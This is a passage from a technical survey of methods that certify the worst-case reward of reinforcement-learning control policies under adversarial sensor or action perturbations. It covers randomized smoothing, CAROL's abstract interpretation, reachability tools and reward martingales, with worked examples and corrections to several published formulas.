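Mu and colleagues also certify reward against attacks on actions, with an l0 budget that limits how many actions the adversary may change in an episode. The policy adds randomness to its actions instead of its observations, taking its preferred action with probability 1 − κ at each step and a different one with probability κ. They tested κ = 0.16 and κ = 0.3 on Cartpole, which has two actions, with budgets of up to 10 changes.

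Suppose the adversary replaces the preferred action before the random choice. With two actions, this swaps the probabilities κ and 1 − κ at that step, which multiplies the probability of any episode by at most (1 − κ)/κ. That factor is 5.25 for κ = 0.16 and 2.33 for κ = 0.3. If 5 per cent of undisturbed episodes fail, one replacement can raise the failure rate to at most 26 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. More randomness gives a stronger certificate, but the agent makes more mistakes when nobody attacks it.

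The factors multiply, so three changes at κ = 0.3 give a limit of 64 per cent. This limit is pessimistic, because an episode reaches the full factor only if the random choice goes against the preferred action at all three steps. ReCePS accounts for this with the Rényi divergence, which depends on an average of a power of z. With the best power, the limit is about 51 per cent. The exact limit, from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is 40 per cent. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, had earlier derived guarantees for classifiers with discrete inputs.

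The method does not work for motor torques. It requires the undisturbed policy to have some chance of taking whatever action the adversary substitutes. A policy that usually outputs a torque of exactly 0.5 and occasionally draws a random one has zero probability of producing exactly 0.7, so the factor is infinite if the adversary substitutes 0.7.

Adding Gaussian noise to the torques avoids this problem for attacks of limited l2 size. The proof of Kumar and colleagues works for any quantity that both the adversary and the noise perturb, provided the adversary chooses each shift without knowing the current noise. With noise of standard deviation σ on every torque, the certified success rate is again Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), where B is now the total size of the torque errors. In long episodes, small constant torque errors therefore weaken the certificate as much as small constant sensor errors do.

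### Exponential utility

In September 2026 Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to goals that penalise variable outcomes. They replace the mean total reward with the exponential utility

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0.

For β near zero, U is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variation more. As β goes to minus infinity, U approaches the worst outcome. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, which Li and colleagues normalise.

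Because β is negative, the utility falls as E[exp(βJ)] rises. The adversary therefore maximises this expectation, and the same dual applies with −exp(βJ) in place of J. Converting the result back with (1/β) ln gives the certificate. The published pseudo-code applies the exponential at every time step, but the definition applies it only once, to the total reward.

The driving policy from before earns 90 in 95 per cent of episodes and −40 in the rest. With β = −0.01, B = σ and no sampling error, the bounds are:

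| Measure | No attack | Total variation | Hockey-stick with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83.5 | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Exponential utility | 77.5 | 13.2 | 37.4 |

The attack lowers the utility more than the mean because it makes the rare bad outcome common. Policy smoothing gives the same figures as the last column here. It bounds the whole distribution of total reward, so a bound on the utility is as easy to compute as a bound on the mean.

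### Risk-averse training

Li and colleagues also used exponential utility as a training objective, with a β that need not match the one in the certificate. Their three test tasks were CartPole, a machine-replacement problem, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. All three have discrete actions, so the study has no results for continuous control.

Risk-averse training generally produced higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as training became more risk-averse, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The same pattern appeared on all three tasks, for both l1 and l2 budgets, and for certificates on both the mean and a risk-averse utility. Each training setting has only one policy, so the exact turning point may be partly due to chance.

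The machine-replacement problem suggests a reason for the pattern. A machine wears out at random, and at each step the agent either does nothing or pays 2 to restore it to nearly new. If the machine reaches the last stage of wear, the agent must repair it at a cost of 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. Li and colleagues explain that risk-averse training lowers this threshold, and that a policy that repairs early is more likely to make the same decision even if it misreads the wear. A policy that repairs at every step is unaffected by false readings, but it pays 2 each time.

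The advantage at large budgets is less certain. On Lunar Lander the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. At a budget of 0.2 the total variation threshold is already 0.95, so the certified mean gives 95 per cent of the weight to the lowest reward. If that is the lowest reward possible in the environment, all policies have almost the same bound at budgets of 0.2 and above. Large differences between policies would have to come from using each policy's lowest recorded reward instead. Such differences could still indicate that risk-averse policies have milder bad episodes, but they would not be guarantees.

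The misprinted hockey-stick threshold could also have affected the reported l2 bounds. The printed formula is correct for σ = 0.5, the value used in the machine-replacement experiments. If the program used the printed formula for Lunar Lander and CartPole, where σ was 0.05 and 0.2, their l2 bounds are too high for any λ other than 1.

### Attacks after the first observation

The thresholds above are for a shift of a single observation. Li and colleagues assume that only the first observation is attacked, arguing that an early disturbance affects everything that follows. This argument is insufficient because a car's adversary may do more harm by waiting for a difficult bend. The certificate requires that no permitted attack, at any time, produce a larger divergence than an attack on the first observation.

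For Gaussian noise and an l2 budget, this follows from the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma of Kumar and colleagues, which reduces every attack to a single shift of size B. The lemma therefore bounds the hockey-stick divergence for every λ. It also bounds every other f-divergence, because each is a weighted combination of hockey-stick divergences. The result extends to every lp budget with p between 1 and 2, because a disturbance's l2 norm is then never larger than its lp norm.

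Above p = 2 the assumption fails. Li and colleagues state their framework for every finite p from 1 upwards, but they give thresholds and experiments only for l1 and l2. For an episode of T steps with d observed quantities, an lp budget of B allows an l2 size of up to

B × (dT)^(1/2 − 1/p),

which the adversary reaches by disturbing every quantity equally at every step. An attack on the first observation alone reaches only B × d^(1/2 − 1/p). Spreading the attack over the episode thus raises its l2 size by a factor of up to T^(1/2 − 1/p). Over 1,000 steps, this factor is 3.2 for p = 3 and 5.6 for p = 4, and it approaches 31.6 as p grows.

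The difference can make a certificate false. Suppose, for example, that the true reading is always 0, the policy outputs whatever it reads, and the task fails if the sum of 1,000 outputs exceeds a limit. Noise alone causes failure in 5 per cent of episodes, and the adversary has an l4 budget of 0.5σ. If the adversary could attack only the first observation, the certified success rate would be 87 per cent. But an adversary that adds 0.089σ to every reading stays within the budget, reaches an l2 size of 2.8σ and lowers the success rate to 12 per cent.

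Converting the budget B to B × (dT)^(1/2 − 1/p) before using it as the shift in the threshold formulas makes the certificate valid. For long episodes or image observations, however, the certificate will often be too low to be useful.

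## Bounding the worst-case reward with a learned model of the environment

The certificates for smoothed policies need no knowledge of the environment, but the policy has to run with added noise. With a model of the environment, one can certify a policy that runs without added noise. To do this, one starts with every observation an adversary could produce, computes which actions and states could follow, and adds up the lowest possible reward at each step.

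*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) bounds the worst-case total reward using a model of the environment that the agent learns from experience. Its method, CAROL, uses abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. CAROL follows these sets from step to step, so it accounts for effects that build up over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that methods that check each step separately cannot account for these effects.

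### From a range of observations to a range of rewards

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a two-step example with known equations. The state s starts at 1, and the policy's action a equals the observed state. The reward is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus Gaussian noise e with mean 0. An adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5.

1. The first observation lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does the first action.
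2. The first reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The next state lies in the same range, shifted by e.
3. The second observation and action lie between 1 and 3, shifted by e.
4. The second reward lies between 2.5 and 5.5, shifted by 2e.

The total is therefore at least 4 + 2e, and its mean is at least 4, compared with a clean reward of 6. This bound is exact, because an adversary that subtracts 0.5 from both observations achieves it. Every quantity in the example rises with the observations, so they can all reach their lowest values together.

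### How over-approximation grows

The ranges become too wide when the policy corrects errors, as most controllers do. In the stable system from before, x′ = x + u, the policy is u = −0.5 × x_observed, and each observation may be off by 0.1. A high x produces a low u, and the two partly cancel, but interval arithmetic combines the highest x with the highest u. If x lies within ±w, the next state lies within ±(0.5w + 0.05), but interval arithmetic gives ±(1.5w + 0.05).

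| Steps | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.097 | ±0.66 |
| 10 | ±0.100 | ±5.7 |
| 20 | ±0.100 | ±332 |

If the reward is minus the distance from 0, an adversary can reduce the total reward over the first ten steps by at most 0.80, but intervals certify only that the reduction is at most 10.3.

Linear bounds avoid the problem here if the program applies them to the policy and the model as a single function, because the terms in x then cancel correctly. With several state variables, some of the problem returns if the program converts the result to a box after each step, since a box cannot represent how two variables vary together. CAROL uses intervals during training and linear bounds for the final certificate.

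### Learning the model and the policy together

CAROL trains a neural network on recorded steps to predict the next state and reward. It allows for prediction errors by widening every predicted state and reward by a margin ε_E. In the two-step example, a margin of 0.1 lowers the certified reward from 4 to 3.6.

The certificate concerns the mean reward, so CAROL averages over the environment's own randomness. It draws a starting state and all the noise for a run, computes the lowest reward for that draw, and averages these rewards over many draws. In effect, the adversary knows the noise in advance, so the average also covers every weaker adversary. The method requires noise whose distribution does not depend on the state or action.

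The reward bound also steers training. Interval bounds consist of simple operations on the network's weights, so a program can compute how a small change in each weight would affect the bound. Let R° be the reward of an undisturbed run in the model and R_min the bound for the same run. CAROL minimises

ordinary policy loss + λ(R° − R_min − Δ),

where Δ is the largest acceptable gap. The multiplier λ rises while the gap exceeds Δ and falls when it is smaller. In the experiments, this penalty covered only one step at a time.

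In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues stated that the algorithm converges to a policy that passes the check. In the published version, they prove only that if some policy meets the limit, then so does any exact solution of the optimisation problem. Training a neural network by gradient descent may not find such a solution.

### From the model to the real environment

The main theorem concerns R, the mean reward in the real environment under the worst permitted adversary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

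R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) × C.

Here R̂ is the average of the N computed bounds, Var is the variance of a single bound, T is the number of steps, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error at a step exceeds ε_E. The second term allows for sampling error. The third allows for runs in which the model is wrong by more than the margin, and C limits how far the computed bound can then be above the true reward:

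C = L_r(1 + L_π) d_E × Σₜ (1 + q + … + q^(t−1)), with q = L_E L_π.

The sum runs over the steps t from 0 to T − 1, and its term for t = 0 is zero. L_r, L_π and L_E are Lipschitz constants of the reward, the policy and the model, and d_E is the largest error the model makes anywhere.

The published q is too small. It should be L_E(1 + L_π), because an error in the state affects the next state directly as well as through the action. In the two-step example, the policy sets a = s, so the next state is 2s plus noise, and any error in the state doubles at each step. But L_E and L_π are both 1, so the published q is 1. Over ten steps, the published C is 90d_E and the corrected C is 2,026d_E. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also bounds the difference in total reward between a learned model and the real system. It avoids this mistake by assuming a single Lipschitz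 constant for the environment and policy together.

C matters because the experiments used δ_E = 0.1, which makes the factor multiplying C 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. To keep this factor at 0.05 over a 1,000-step episode, δ_E must be about 0.00005. The sampling term is smaller but not negligible. With 25 runs and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.89 standard deviations of the computed bounds. Yang and colleagues plot values of R̂ as the certified rewards, without subtracting either term.

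Only part of the certificate is a machine-checked proof:

| Part of the certificate | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lowest reward in the model, for one starting state and one draw of noise | Computed proof |
| Mean over starting states and noise | Random sampling, with Chebyshev's inequality |
| Size of the model's error | Measurement on recorded steps |
| The same error rate when an adversary is present | Assumption |
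| Gaussian noise, Lipschitz constants and d_E | Assumption |

The assumption about the error rate is the hardest to justify. Ideally, ε_E would cover the model's largest error over all states and actions. Yang and colleagues could not measure this, so they estimated the error on states that random policies visited. An adversary may drive the robot into states with little training data, where the model's error is larger than ε_E. The theorem then no longer applies, even if the computed proof is correct.

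### Tests on four simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, four robots with continuous states and actions in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. In training, the per-step budget for every observed quantity was 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for Walker2d and Ant. Long runs were so difficult to certify that the main certificates use a budget of only 1/255 (about 0.004), 13 to 19 times smaller than in training.

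Even at this budget, the certificates cover only short runs. CAROL no longer gave a good bound for Ant at a horizon of 10 steps, or for HalfCheetah at 20. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated effect of the attack and to over-approximation. Setting the model error to zero raised the bounds and gave Walker2d reasonable bounds over longer horizons, so model error also limited the bounds there.

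Yang and colleagues compared CAROL with two robust training methods, SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and RADIAL-PPO, which appeared earlier as Radial. Neither learns a model of the environment, so they trained five extra models on data from random policies and used them to certify every method. CAROL had consistently higher certified rewards than both. The paper shows the results only as bar charts of the bound per step, without printed values. Some bars represent minus infinity, meaning the verifier found no bound.

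Yang and colleagues also measured the total reward over full episodes, this time with the larger training budgets. MBPO, the algorithm CAROL builds on, trains a policy partly on runs in a learned model and has no protection against attacks. Each entry gives the mean clean reward, then the mean reward under attack:

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
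| Ant | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 | 5,697 → 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 → 3,616 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 | 3,784 → 3,774 |

CAROL's protection reduced clean reward only slightly except on HalfCheetah, where results varied widely between episodes (standard deviation 2,402). Its lead over SA-PPO on Ant was much smaller than the spread between episodes.

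The attack was not a severe test. It disturbs each observation to change the current action as much as possible, and in three of the sixteen cases the mean reward was higher with the attack than without it. Yang and colleagues did not test the stronger learned adversaries.

The interval bounds make each training step take about twice as long in CAROL as in MBPO, but the learned model saves time by reducing the number of steps needed. On Ant, a variant that trained the policy on runs in the real environment needed 5 million steps, compared with 900,000 for CAROL.

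### Reachable sets when the equations are known

If engineers know a system's equations, they can avoid model learning and its errors. Several software tools can then compute over-approximations of the system's reachable set, which is the set of states it can reach by a given time. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these tools, CORA, to certify total reward.

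CORA represents the states by a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. This keeps track of how quantities depend on the same unknown numbers, which intervals do not. In the stable system, the state after one step is 0.05b₁, where the unknown number b₁ represents the first sensor error. The next action is −0.025b₁ + 0.05b₂, with b₂ for the second error. Adding this action to the state gives a new state of 0.025b₁ + 0.05b₂, which has an exact range of ±0.075, whereas intervals give ±0.125.

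Suppose the reward at each step is minus a weighted distance from a target s*. If the reachable set at time t has centre c and extends by hᵢ either way in coordinate i, then

total reward ≥ −Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ(|cᵢ − s*ᵢ| + hᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of coordinate i. Wendl and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which uses the half-width of the weighted sum of the coordinates. That can be too small. If two coordinates with weight 1 always have opposite errors of up to 1, their sum never changes, so the printed formula adds no loss, although the loss can reach 2. The formulas agree when only one coordinate has a weight.

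The tests covered a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two simplified quadrotors (drones with four rotors). The policy networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. When training penalised large sets of possible actions, CORA could verify the resulting policies for disturbances up to nine times larger than with other training methods. Policies trained against simulated attacks had no better verified reward than ordinary ones, although they did better against the attacks they had trained on.

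Smaller sets also made verification faster. On the navigation task, CORA verified the specially trained policy in 2 seconds and an ordinary one in 423 seconds. Two of the other three tools could not verify the ordinary policy.

This approach has not produced bounds for the robots used to test CAROL. Wendl and colleagues tested their method on Hopper only with attacks, because existing tools do not support MuJoCo's complex dynamics. They describe provable bounds on total reward there as "currently out of reach". CAROL computes bounds for these robots, but the proof it computes applies to the learned network that replaces the simulator.

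### Longer horizons and more state variables

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools combining neural network bounds with a model of the environment often had large over-approximation errors. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) reduce these errors by keeping a linear formula for the state from one step to the next, plus an interval for the remaining error. Their program, DiffReach, accepts known equations as well as learned models.

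One test of the method used six simulated quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, the computed ranges of position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 random runs. The calculation took 0.2 seconds on one graphics card. The ranges were looser for a robot arm with ten joints, where the computed range for the position of the tip was 1.8 times as wide as the sampled one in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Splitting the set of starting states into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

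These horizons are far longer than CAROL's 10 to 20 steps, but the problem is also easier because only the starting state is uncertain, whereas CAROL allows a new observation error at every step. The horizon is still limited. When Shen and Chou extended the runs of a single quadrotor with a neural controller to five times their original length, 42 per cent of the computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set lowered this to 24 per cent. DiffReach bounds only states, but the formula for zonotopes could convert its sets into a reward bound.

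Other work certifies safety over a fixed number of steps. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu and Zhang (2024) train policies on gradually longer horizons and verify some of them for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods could. Their proofs assume that the neural network model is the true environment.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method, ReCORS, runs the policy in the real environment and records the error in the model's predictions after 1 step, 2 steps and so on. It then uses a high percentile of these errors as a margin around new predictions, a technique called conformal prediction. Since ReCORS measures the error after t steps directly, it doesn't need to multiply one-step errors by a Lipschitz constant. On CartPole, it certified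 a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. The tests also included HalfCheetah and a navigation task with 72 state variables.

The number of recorded runs limits the horizon. One version of ReCORS divides a 10 per cent error allowance equally among the steps. With 1,000 runs, this works for at most 100 steps, because a longer horizon would require a margin larger than any recorded error.

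The certified probability is also modest. With the settings that Ma and colleagues chose, the theorem can certify at most 83 per cent safety, even if all 2,000 test predictions are safe. If none of the 1,000 recorded runs were unsafe, counting failures would give a stronger result without a model, because the Clopper–Pearson bound would certify 99.7 per cent safety at 95 per cent confidence. The model is more useful during training, where it provides a differentiable safety estimate.

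Neither guarantee covers an adversary who disturbs the observations, because the recorded runs contain no attacks. Certifying reward against every permitted disturbance would still require passing the whole set of possible observations through the policy, as CAROL does, and finding an error margin that holds in every state the adversary can make the system reach.

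## Proving reward bounds with a function over states

Reachable sets tend to widen with every step, so reward bounds built on them cover only short runs. An alternative is to find a single function h that satisfies a one-step condition at every state. Such a function bounds the mean total reward for episodes of any length.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains neural networks to serve as h. It adapts the idea from *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019), which bounds the running costs of programs that make random choices. In the 2023 paper, the policy and the environment are deterministic, and the randomness comes from observation noise with a known distribution.

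### The one-step condition

A function h is a lower reward submartingale if, at every non-terminal state s,

r(s) + E[h(s′)] ≥ h(s),

where r(s) is the reward for the step and E[h(s′)] is the mean of h at the next state. An upper reward supermartingale satisfies the same condition with ≤. In both cases, h must lie between two constants K and K′ at every terminal state. From a starting state s₀, the bounds are:

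- mean total reward ≥ h(s₀) − K′ for the lower version,
- mean total reward ≤ h(s₀) − K for the upper version.

Suppose an agent is s steps from its goal and pays 1 per step. With probability 0.9 it reads its position correctly and advances, and otherwise it stays where it is. Take h(s) = −s/0.9, which is 0 at the goal, so K = K′ = 0. Then

−1 + 0.9 × h(s − 1) + 0.1 × h(s) = −1 − (s − 1) − s/9 = −s/0.9.

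The condition holds with equality, so h is both an upper and a lower certificate, and the mean total reward is exactly −s/0.9. From 100 steps away, this is −111.1. Less exact functions can still give valid bounds. For example, −1.2s satisfies the lower condition and −s satisfies the upper one, so the mean from 100 steps away is between −120 and −100.

The proof tracks Yₙ, the reward collected in the first n steps plus the value of h at the current state. For the lower bound, the condition means that Y does not fall on average at any step. The episode ends at a random time T. If T has a finite mean and no step changes Y by more than a fixed amount, the optional stopping theorem implies that the mean of Y at time T is at least its starting value, h(s₀). At that time, Y is the total reward plus a terminal value of at most K′, so the mean total reward is at least h(s₀) − K′.

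### Why the episode must end

The continuous mountain car shows why the proof needs a finite mean for T. A policy that always outputs zero force collects no reward. If h is 0 at the goal and 1,000,000 everywhere else, the condition becomes 0 + 1,000,000 ≥ 1,000,000 at every state from which the car cannot reach the goal in one step, so h appears to certify a reward of 1,000,000. In *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) warns that such proofs fail when people confuse the function with the random process it generates.

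Zhi and colleagues therefore check termination separately, using a ranking function that is never negative and falls by at least some ε on average at every step. The mean episode length is then at most the function's starting value divided by ε. In the walk, the distance s falls by 0.9 per step on average, which gives the exact mean length, s/0.9.

This check requires a model. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify that an agent reaches its target with probability 1. If the walking agent had a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of getting stuck forever, its mean total reward would be minus infinity, but 10,000 recorded runs would almost certainly not show it getting stuck. Knowing a lower limit on all nonzero transition probabilities makes it possible to learn a certificate for the mean arrival time.

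Requiring termination is awkward for balancing tasks. A CartPole episode usually ends when the pole falls, so a policy that balanced the pole forever would violate the requirement. A time limit fixes this, but h must then depend on the number of steps taken as well as the state. Discounting also removes the requirement. If h is bounded and r(s) + γE[h(s′)] ≥ h(s) everywhere, with h = 0 at terminal states, then h is a lower bound on the discounted reward even if the episode never ends.

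### Rewards that depend on the action

Zhi and colleagues define r(s) as the reward for the action the policy would take without noise, but the agent receives the reward for the noisy action. The certificate can therefore be false if the reward depends on the action.

Suppose the walking agent receives a reward of −3 instead of −1 when it misreads its position. The mean reward per step is then −1.2, and the true mean total from 100 steps away is −133.3. The undisturbed action still gives −1, so h(s) = −s/0.9 satisfies the printed condition and certifies a total of −111.1.

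The program's actual check avoids this error by replacing r(s) with r_min, the lowest reward possible anywhere, for lower bounds, and with r_max, the highest, for upper bounds. The certificate is then valid but can be very loose. In the example, the check uses a reward of −3 at every step and gives a lower bound of −333.3.

No lower bound obtained this way can exceed r_min times the mean episode length. On the continuous mountain car, r_min is −0.1, so the bound is negative even for a policy that earns 90. Termination guarantees the 100 points for reaching the goal, so one could leave them out of the calculation and add them afterwards, but the bound would still include the penalty for full force at every step. It is better to use the mean reward of the noisy action at each state, as the proof requires.

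The standard versions of CartPole and discrete MountainCar do not show the difference, because the reward per step is +1 in CartPole and −1 in MountainCar, whatever the agent does.

### Training and checking the network

The program trains h on a grid of states with a three-part loss. The first part penalises terminal values outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The second penalises violations of the one-step condition, with the mean over noise estimated from samples. The third pushes the bound towards simulated rewards, and the bounds were looser without it. For a lower certificate, the third part stops pushing once the bound reaches the worst simulated total minus 0.1, which may be well below the mean total.

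A trained network is only a candidate until it passes a check over the whole state space. The program tests a stricter condition at grid points and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the lower condition becomes

r_min + E[h(s′)] ≥ h(s) + τL_h(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)),

where L_h, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of h, the environment and the policy. Points that fail become counterexamples and join the training data. The program then makes the grid finer and trains again, until h passes or 60 minutes have gone by.

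To bound the mean of h at the next state, the program divides the possible noise into cells and applies interval arithmetic to each. The printed formula weights each cell by its volume when it should use the cell's probability. For uniform noise of ±0.2 in each reading, the volumes add up to less than 1, which moves the computed mean closer to zero and can make a lower bound on a negative h too high.

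The calculation is easier for policies that divide the state space into regions and take the same action throughout each one. The program can then compute the exact probability that a noisy observation falls in each region. This reduced the total time by up to 35 per cent.

The margin formula also requires a Lipschitz policy. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value is not Lipschitz, because its choice jumps at the boundary between two actions. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, however, moving the true state by 0.02 changes the action probabilities by at most 0.08 in total variation distance, so a valid margin can use this bound in place of L_π.

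The policy's value function satisfies the one-step condition with equality, so it is a natural candidate for h. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for task completion in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. If the rewards are suitable and the policy completes the task with probability 1, then 1/(1 − γ) minus its value function is a certificate of this. One can therefore evaluate the policy and check the result instead of solving a constrained optimisation problem. The theory covers continuous states, but the experiments used a finite grid world.

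### Results on four control tasks

Zhi and colleagues tested MountainCar, CartPole, and two benchmarks from reachability analysis called B1 and B2. Only B1 and B2 have continuous actions, with policies trained by DDPG. The table gives the combined training and checking time for policies that act on the raw state:

| Task | State variables | Actions | Noise | Upper certificate | Lower certificate |
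|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | Discrete | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 2,076 s | 2,302 s |
| MountainCar | 2 | Discrete | Uniform, ±0.1 | 1,240 s | – |
| B1 | 2 | Continuous | Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 623 s | 1,036 s |
| B2 | 2 | Continuous | Uniform, ±0.1 | 1,419 s | – |

Checking alone took 873 seconds for CartPole's upper certificate and 53 seconds for B1's. The appendix lists a different total for B1, 1,427 seconds, but that row is probably a copying error because it is identical to a CartPole row in the main results.

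The researchers compared the bounds with 200 simulated episodes for each starting state and report that the bounds tightly enclosed the results, though they show this only in plots. On MountainCar, stronger noise lowered the reward but did not clearly widen the gap between the bounds.

The starting grid made a large difference. Training timed out on CartPole, B1 and B2 with τ = 0.04 but succeeded on all three with τ = 0.02. On MountainCar, starting from τ = 0.014 instead of 0.01 nearly tripled the time.

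The MountainCar result is hard to reconcile with the published check. If the car starts at −0.5 and needs 100 steps to reach the goal at 0.5, and the lower bound is −X, then h has to rise by X over a distance of 1, so L_h is at least X. In the task's usual units L_f is at least 2, so the margin for τ = 0.01 is at least 0.03X. The check therefore requires h to rise by at least 1 + 0.03X per step at grid points, but the average rise over the episode is only 0.01X. Only a function that oscillated sharply between neighbouring grid points could pass. A smooth h would need a τ of about 0.0003 to give a bound within 10 per cent of the true mean, and therefore nearly three million grid points instead of about 2,500. The experiment may have used rescaled states, since noise of ±0.1 exceeds the range of velocities in the usual units.

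Like a table of states, the grid grows steeply with the number of state variables. If each variable has a range of 1 and τ is 0.02, two variables need 2,500 points and four need 100 million.

### Bounding the probability of a low total

Zhi and colleagues also bound the probability that the total reward falls below some level c. For c below the certified lower bound on the mean, their theorem states that

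P(total reward ≤ c) ≤ α + β exp(−γc²),

with constants that depend on the system and on h (γ here is not the discount factor). The theorem requires that the probability of an episode lasting more than n steps fall exponentially with n, and that each step change h by a bounded amount.

The proof picks a number of steps n* and treats longer episodes separately. Their probability is α, which a large n* makes as small as desired. For the other episodes, Hoeffding's inequality for martingales gives the term

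exp(−2λ²/(n*w²)),

where λ is the distance from c up to the certified mean and w is the width of the range within which Y can change in one step. The published proof leaves out n*, as if the episode had only one step.

The error matters in the walk from 100 steps away. The probability of a total of −117 or less is 7 per cent, but the published term is 0.0000008. The table compares it with three valid bounds:

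| | Total ≤ −117 | Total ≤ −140 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.07 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Published term | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| Corrected, with n* = 130 | 0.65 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exponential supermartingale | 0.31 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Variance (Cantelli's inequality) | 0.26 | 0.015 |

In the published plots, the calculated bounds nevertheless lie above the simulated frequencies. This can happen if the assumed limit on the change in h is much larger than the actual changes.

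The last two methods come from the analysis of random programs. *Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations* (2020) bounds the mean of an exponential of the total cost. For the walk, the method needs a function g that is 1 at the goal and satisfies exp(θ) × E[g(s′)] ≤ g(s) for some θ > 0. The probability that the total cost is at least C is then at most g(s₀) × exp(−θC). *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (2020) bounds the variance and higher moments of the total cost. In the walk, the variance gives the tightest bound when C is near the mean, but the exponential method gives a much tighter bound when C is far above the mean.

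### From random noise to an adversary

The certificates of Zhi and colleagues cover sensor noise with a known distribution, but not errors chosen by an adversary. Repeated simulation can also bound the reward under random noise, but only with statistical confidence. A reward martingale gives bounds that are certain and cover every starting state at once.

Wang and colleagues' original method already allows for choices that are not random. Where a program may take any of several branches, their condition uses the one with the highest expected cost. Applied to a policy, this gives a lower bound on reward against an adversary if

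min over permitted ŝ of [R(s, π(ŝ)) + E[h(s′)]] ≥ h(s)

at every non-terminal state. This is an inequality version of the Bellman equation for the adversary, without discounting. If an adversary could raise the walking agent's chance of standing still from 0.1 to as much as 0.3 at each step, h(s) = −s/0.7 would satisfy the condition and certify −142.9 from 100 steps away. Termination must then hold for every adversary. One who could stop the agent at will would make the mean reward minus infinity.

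Wang and colleagues use polynomials for h and find them by linear programming, so they need no grid. Their method takes polynomial time but does not apply directly to neural network policies.

Both methods also need the environment's equations. *VeRecycle* (2025) deals with changes to part of the environment after certification. In a nine-room navigation task, it took an existing certificate and computed which guarantee still held when the dynamics in one room became unknown. That guarantee concerns the probability of success, not reward. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses unanticipated departures from the assumed model by monitoring the certificate while the system runs. It tests how often the monitor raises an alarm when sensors or gusts differ from that model.

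### Recent certificates for cost

Most recent work on neural certificates concerns safety or stability. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* compares tools by whether they certify robustness or safety and has no category for reward. But a few methods from 2025 and 2026 bound total cost, which is total reward with the sign reversed.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* avoids a grid by using a quadratic function. The 2026 paper studies controllers whose outputs solve an equation inside the network, and gives a matrix inequality that guarantees

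total discounted cost ≤ x₀ᵀPx₀

for every starting state x₀. In the earlier stable system without sensor errors, x′ = 0.5x and u = −0.5x. If each step costs x² + u² and there is no discounting, P = 1.67 satisfies the condition and gives the exact total. A start drawn at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 has a mean cost of 6.7.

For systems with contacts, such as legged robots, *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) includes a bound on the mean number of contacts. If its certificate V is never negative and falls by at least ζ on average with each contact, this mean is at most V(x₀)/ζ. In a task that subtracts 1 point per contact, this also bounds the mean total reward.

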